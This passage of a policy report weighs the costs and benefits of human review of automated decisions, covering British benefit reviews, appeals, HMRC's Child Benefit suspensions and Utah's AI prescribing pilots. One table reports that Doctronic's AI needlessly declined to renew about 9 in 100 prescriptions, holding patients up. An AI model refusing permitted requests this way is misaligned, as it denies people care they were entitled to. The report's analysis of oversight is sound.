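| Loss from bad overrides | 16,000 | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Cost of reviews | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Net value | −6,000 | +5,200 | −11,200 |

The operators do more good than harm in every column, but only the selected cases contain enough overrides to pay for the reviews. Review breaks even when

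q = (L + c/o) / (G + L).

About 67 per cent of operators' overrides must be good if they review everything, compared with about 53 per cent if they review only the 300 cases.

Human review can go from a net gain to a net loss when the software improves. The operator in the earlier theoretical example corrected 80 per cent of errors and spoiled 10 per cent of right recommendations. With the gains and costs used here, that operator is worth 28,000 per 1,000 cases when the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but costs the agency 16,000 per 1,000 cases when it is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

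The cost per review should include the cost of waiting. If the delay costs each person 5, reviewing all 1,000 cases loses 11,000 instead of 6,000, and 900 people wait for a result that does not change. The agency must also subtract the fixed cost of explanations and logs.

Because the formula uses averages, it cannot show unequal treatment. If one operator overrides 5 per cent of cases and another overrides 15 per cent of similar ones, the total may look acceptable even though people's results depend on which operator handled their case.

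### What audits have measured

The fullest official figures come from reviews of existing claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses simple rules to flag claims that look likely to be wrong, and adds some at random. An agent then asks for evidence and interviews the claimant by telephone. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP spent about £358 million on 1.15 million of these reviews over three years, or £311 each. In 2024-25, each agent completed about one review a day on average.

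DWP estimates that the reviews saved £581 million, or about £505 each. Some of the savings from stopping a wrong payment will also come in later years. But claimants lose the money that the government saves. In its assessment of new debt-recovery powers, DWP treated the money recovered as a gain to the public, cancelled out by the loss to the people repaying it. On that basis, the reviews would be worth much less than £505 each, although many people would say that stopping a payment someone is not entitled to has value in itself.

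The share of reviewed claims that turned out to be wrong fell from 32 per cent to 24 and then 20 per cent as the programme grew from about 950 agents to about 6,060. An agency that reviews its most suspicious cases first should expect such a fall, although a decline in Universal Credit overpayments may also have contributed.

Ministers have given figures for challenges by claimants. The reconsideration figure below is from *Personal Independence Payment* (Timms, 2025) and concerns the disability benefit of that name (PIP). The tribunal figure is from a 2022 answer, *Parliamentary Written Question*.

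| Type of review | Average cost | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a Universal Credit claim, 2022–25 | £311 | The claimant's time |
| Internal reconsideration of a PIP decision, 2024–25 | £82 | Most overheads, the claimant's time |
| Social security tribunal case, 2021–22 | £1,091 | DWP's own costs, the claimant's time |

None of these costs is for checking an allocation system's recommendation, which could be far cheaper. A review as short as those reported at Cigna costs almost nothing but is unlikely to find many errors.

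The average cost of a tribunal case is a poor guide to the cost of one more appeal, because tribunals have large fixed costs. The average rose from £633 to £1,091 in two years mainly because the number of finished cases halved while total spending fell by only 18 per cent.

Reconsideration looks cheap for what it achieves. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to January 2026* show that 27 per cent of reconsiderations changed the award. At £82 per reconsideration, each change cost about £300. Errors that survive until a tribunal hearing cost more. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) puts DWP's administrative costs at £23 million to £29 million for the roughly 59,400 decisions from 2019-20 that claimants overturned on appeal, or about £390 to £490 each.

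The wait may be the larger burden, and some people give up before their appeal is heard. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (Rizzotti and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that nearly 330,000 appeals against British public bodies were open in early 2026. A social security appeal took 35 weeks on average, up from 18 at the start of 2013, and an immigration or asylum appeal took 61. Claimants won 60 per cent of social security hearings between January and March, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*, so most of those who reached a hearing got a better decision than their first but had to wait for it.

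Other costs are unknown even to the organisations that cause them. DWP told Parliament that the full cost of a tribunal "cannot be ascertained" because the courts service pays part of it (Davies, 2024, *Personal Independence Payment*). It also has no figure for the unit cost of successful appeals. DWP cannot separate the cost of building and running its model for benefit advances from its other spending on data, so nobody can work out the net saving from letting that model clear cases without staff. The cost-benefit estimate for Colorado's child protection score included the cost of the software but not of the social workers. Published figures for the cost of explanations and override logs are even harder to find.

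### When an agency acts before it checks

A British programme shows how an agency can save money while its mistakes cost other people money. In August 2025, the tax authority, HMRC, began using travel records to find families who had left the country but still received Child Benefit. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that HMRC had stopped comparing these records with tax data that could show a parent still working in Britain. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee says HMRC at first suspended payments immediately and without warning.

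HMRC opened about 23,800 Child Benefit enquiries in three months. Corrected figures in the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) show that it found incorrect payments in only 40 per cent of them. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for every enquiry, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

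Even so, HMRC estimates that these enquiries saved £60 million before costs. It had assumed savings of £128 million for the year, but it paused the programme to fix the problems. The programme probably still saved the government more than it cost, but that does not count the weeks families went without Child Benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, HMRC could not tell auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment.

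The missing check compared one database with another, so this is not a straightforward comparison of human review with automation. HMRC has since restored the check. Once built, such a check costs little per case and can remove many errors before anyone pays for a reviewer. Staff are better used on errors that no database would reveal.

### Ways to review fewer cases

An agency can spend less by reviewing only the cases in which an error seems most likely. DWP has done something similar since 2022 with requests for an advance on Universal Credit. A model scores each request for fraud risk, and a caseworker decides those that score above a threshold. According to the National Audit Office, the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection, and a referral delays payment by a median of one day compared with automatic approval.

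Reviewing only the cases that a model flags misses errors in the rest. A software fault in Allegheny County made families look safer than they were, and a rule that sent only high scores to staff would have skipped cases they needed to see. The burden of review can also fall unevenly. DWP's model referred older people and foreign nationals for review more often than the confirmed fraud in those groups justified, and everyone it refers has to find extra evidence.

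DWP reduces the first problem by mixing in randomly chosen requests and not telling caseworkers which ones the model picked. Caseworkers therefore cannot simply trust the score, and the random cases show how much fraud the model misses.

An organisation could also review the overrides. Suppose a second person checks all 100 overrides in the invented agency, at a cost of 20 each, and blocks 20 of the 40 bad ones and 6 of the 60 good ones. This costs 2,000, prevents losses of 8,000 and gives up gains of 3,000, so the agency's overall loss falls from 6,000 to 3,000. If the agency could predict bad overrides, as Zalando's software could, it might need to check only some of them. But the second person would never find a wrong recommendation that the first operator had accepted.

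Random sampling is the best way to estimate how often a system makes errors, because every case has a known chance of selection, but it does little for people outside the sample. The EDPS notes that sampling usually takes place after a decision has taken effect, so the harm may already have happened, and that errors affecting particular groups can go unnoticed. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

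HMRC's Child Benefit pilot may have examined too few cases in Northern Ireland to reveal a problem with the travel records, an HMRC official said. Someone from Northern Ireland may fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, leaving a record of departure but none of return. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that the pilot involved 200,000 recipients and flagged 5,000, but that probably only 140 of the cases examined were in Northern Ireland.

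A third possibility is to review only adverse decisions, as some American states require for medical refusals. This focuses review on cases where a mistake would deprive someone of help, but it misses wrongful approvals. It is also unclear which decisions are adverse in a joint plan. Household A gets a place in Y, so the software may not record a refusal, even though A would have had better prospects in X.

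The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* imply the following for every 100 requests.

| AI's result | Requests | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | Neither of two doctors would approve about 2 on the information available |
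| Do not renew | 28 | The AI was too cautious in about 9 |

Doctors who reviewed only the AI's refusals would find the 9 patients it had needlessly held up but miss the 2 doubtful renewals, which may be the more dangerous mistakes. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

### Review that tapers with experience

Utah's prescribing pilots are a clear example of human review that shrinks as a system builds a track record, although they do not ration anything scarce. In October 2026, the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews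 them afterwards, once a week. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent once a month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To move past that stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that should block a prescription. The company must report any serious failure within 24 hours and return to full review.

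A hundred patients are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If the AI makes no serious mistake in 100 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 cases without one, the upper limit is about 0.6 per cent. If the AI later writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 are dangerous, a random 10 per cent sample would miss all 5 about 59 per cent of the time.

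This may be acceptable for acne creams, because the usual side effects are redness and peeling. The same schedule would be much riskier for a decision to stop someone's benefits.

Experience can also go out of date when the software or the patients change. Utah has dealt with one version of this problem by changing when Doctronic can move to lighter review. The threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total but is now 250 for each group of medicines, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer counts towards antidepressants.

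Whether a system can move to the next stage depends on how the state measures agreement. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's renewals, or 97 per cent if approval from either of two doctors is enough. Doctronic has its own benchmarks, but under a 95 per cent rule like Nolla's, these results would pass only by the second measure.

The second doctors backed only about a third of the first doctors' objections. This disagreement shows how much a patient's result depends on the reviewer. The objections may still have been worthwhile, because the first doctors were only asking for more information. If a needless request loses 50 and a justified one gains 500, asking is worthwhile on average when more than about 9 per cent of requests are justified, not counting the cost of the review itself.

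Reviewers may also become less careful as errors become rarer. Airport security staff face the same problem, so their X-ray machines sometimes insert fake images of weapons to keep them alert. The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. An agency that added known errors to its caseworkers' queues would also learn how many they catch, which it needs to know to use the formula.

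### Review that does not pay for itself

The formula gives no value to a hearing that leaves the result unchanged. Many people would object to that, because someone about to lose a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to a person who has to listen, whatever the outcome. Adding up gains and losses is also open to objection. Skipping a review saves each taxpayer very little, while one uncorrected error can cause a family to lose its home, and the combined savings do not compensate that family.

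These are good reasons to spend money on hearing people, but most routine review, such as rereading a file and approving the recommendation, doesn't involve hearing anyone. In the invented agency, reviewing the 700 less promising cases loses 11,200. If the figures were pounds, that would pay for about 136 reconsiderations at DWP's cost of £82 each, all for people who dispute the decision and may have new facts.

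Hearing people does not always require much staff time. HMRC now gives families at least a month to show that they are entitled to Child Benefit, and a further month to respond before it considers ending the payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. This means HMRC goes on paying some families who have left the country, but that seems worth the expense when the alternative is to stop a parent's payments before checking with them.

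In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) want people involved in the individual decisions that AI makes about public benefits, and want agencies to provide the staff, time and money to do it properly. But they acknowledge that research does not yet show which kind of oversight works for benefits. Until it does, requiring a person to look at every case could take money away from appeals without catching many errors.

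Since *Mathews v. Eldridge*, American courts have considered the cost of a hearing when deciding whether a person has a right to one. The case for funding a hearing is strongest when a decision would take away something essential and the person can add facts that the software lacks. Even then, the hearing has to come in time to help. Rizzotti and Tomlinson estimate that about 13 per cent more capacity would have prevented the growth in the social security backlog since 2021-22.
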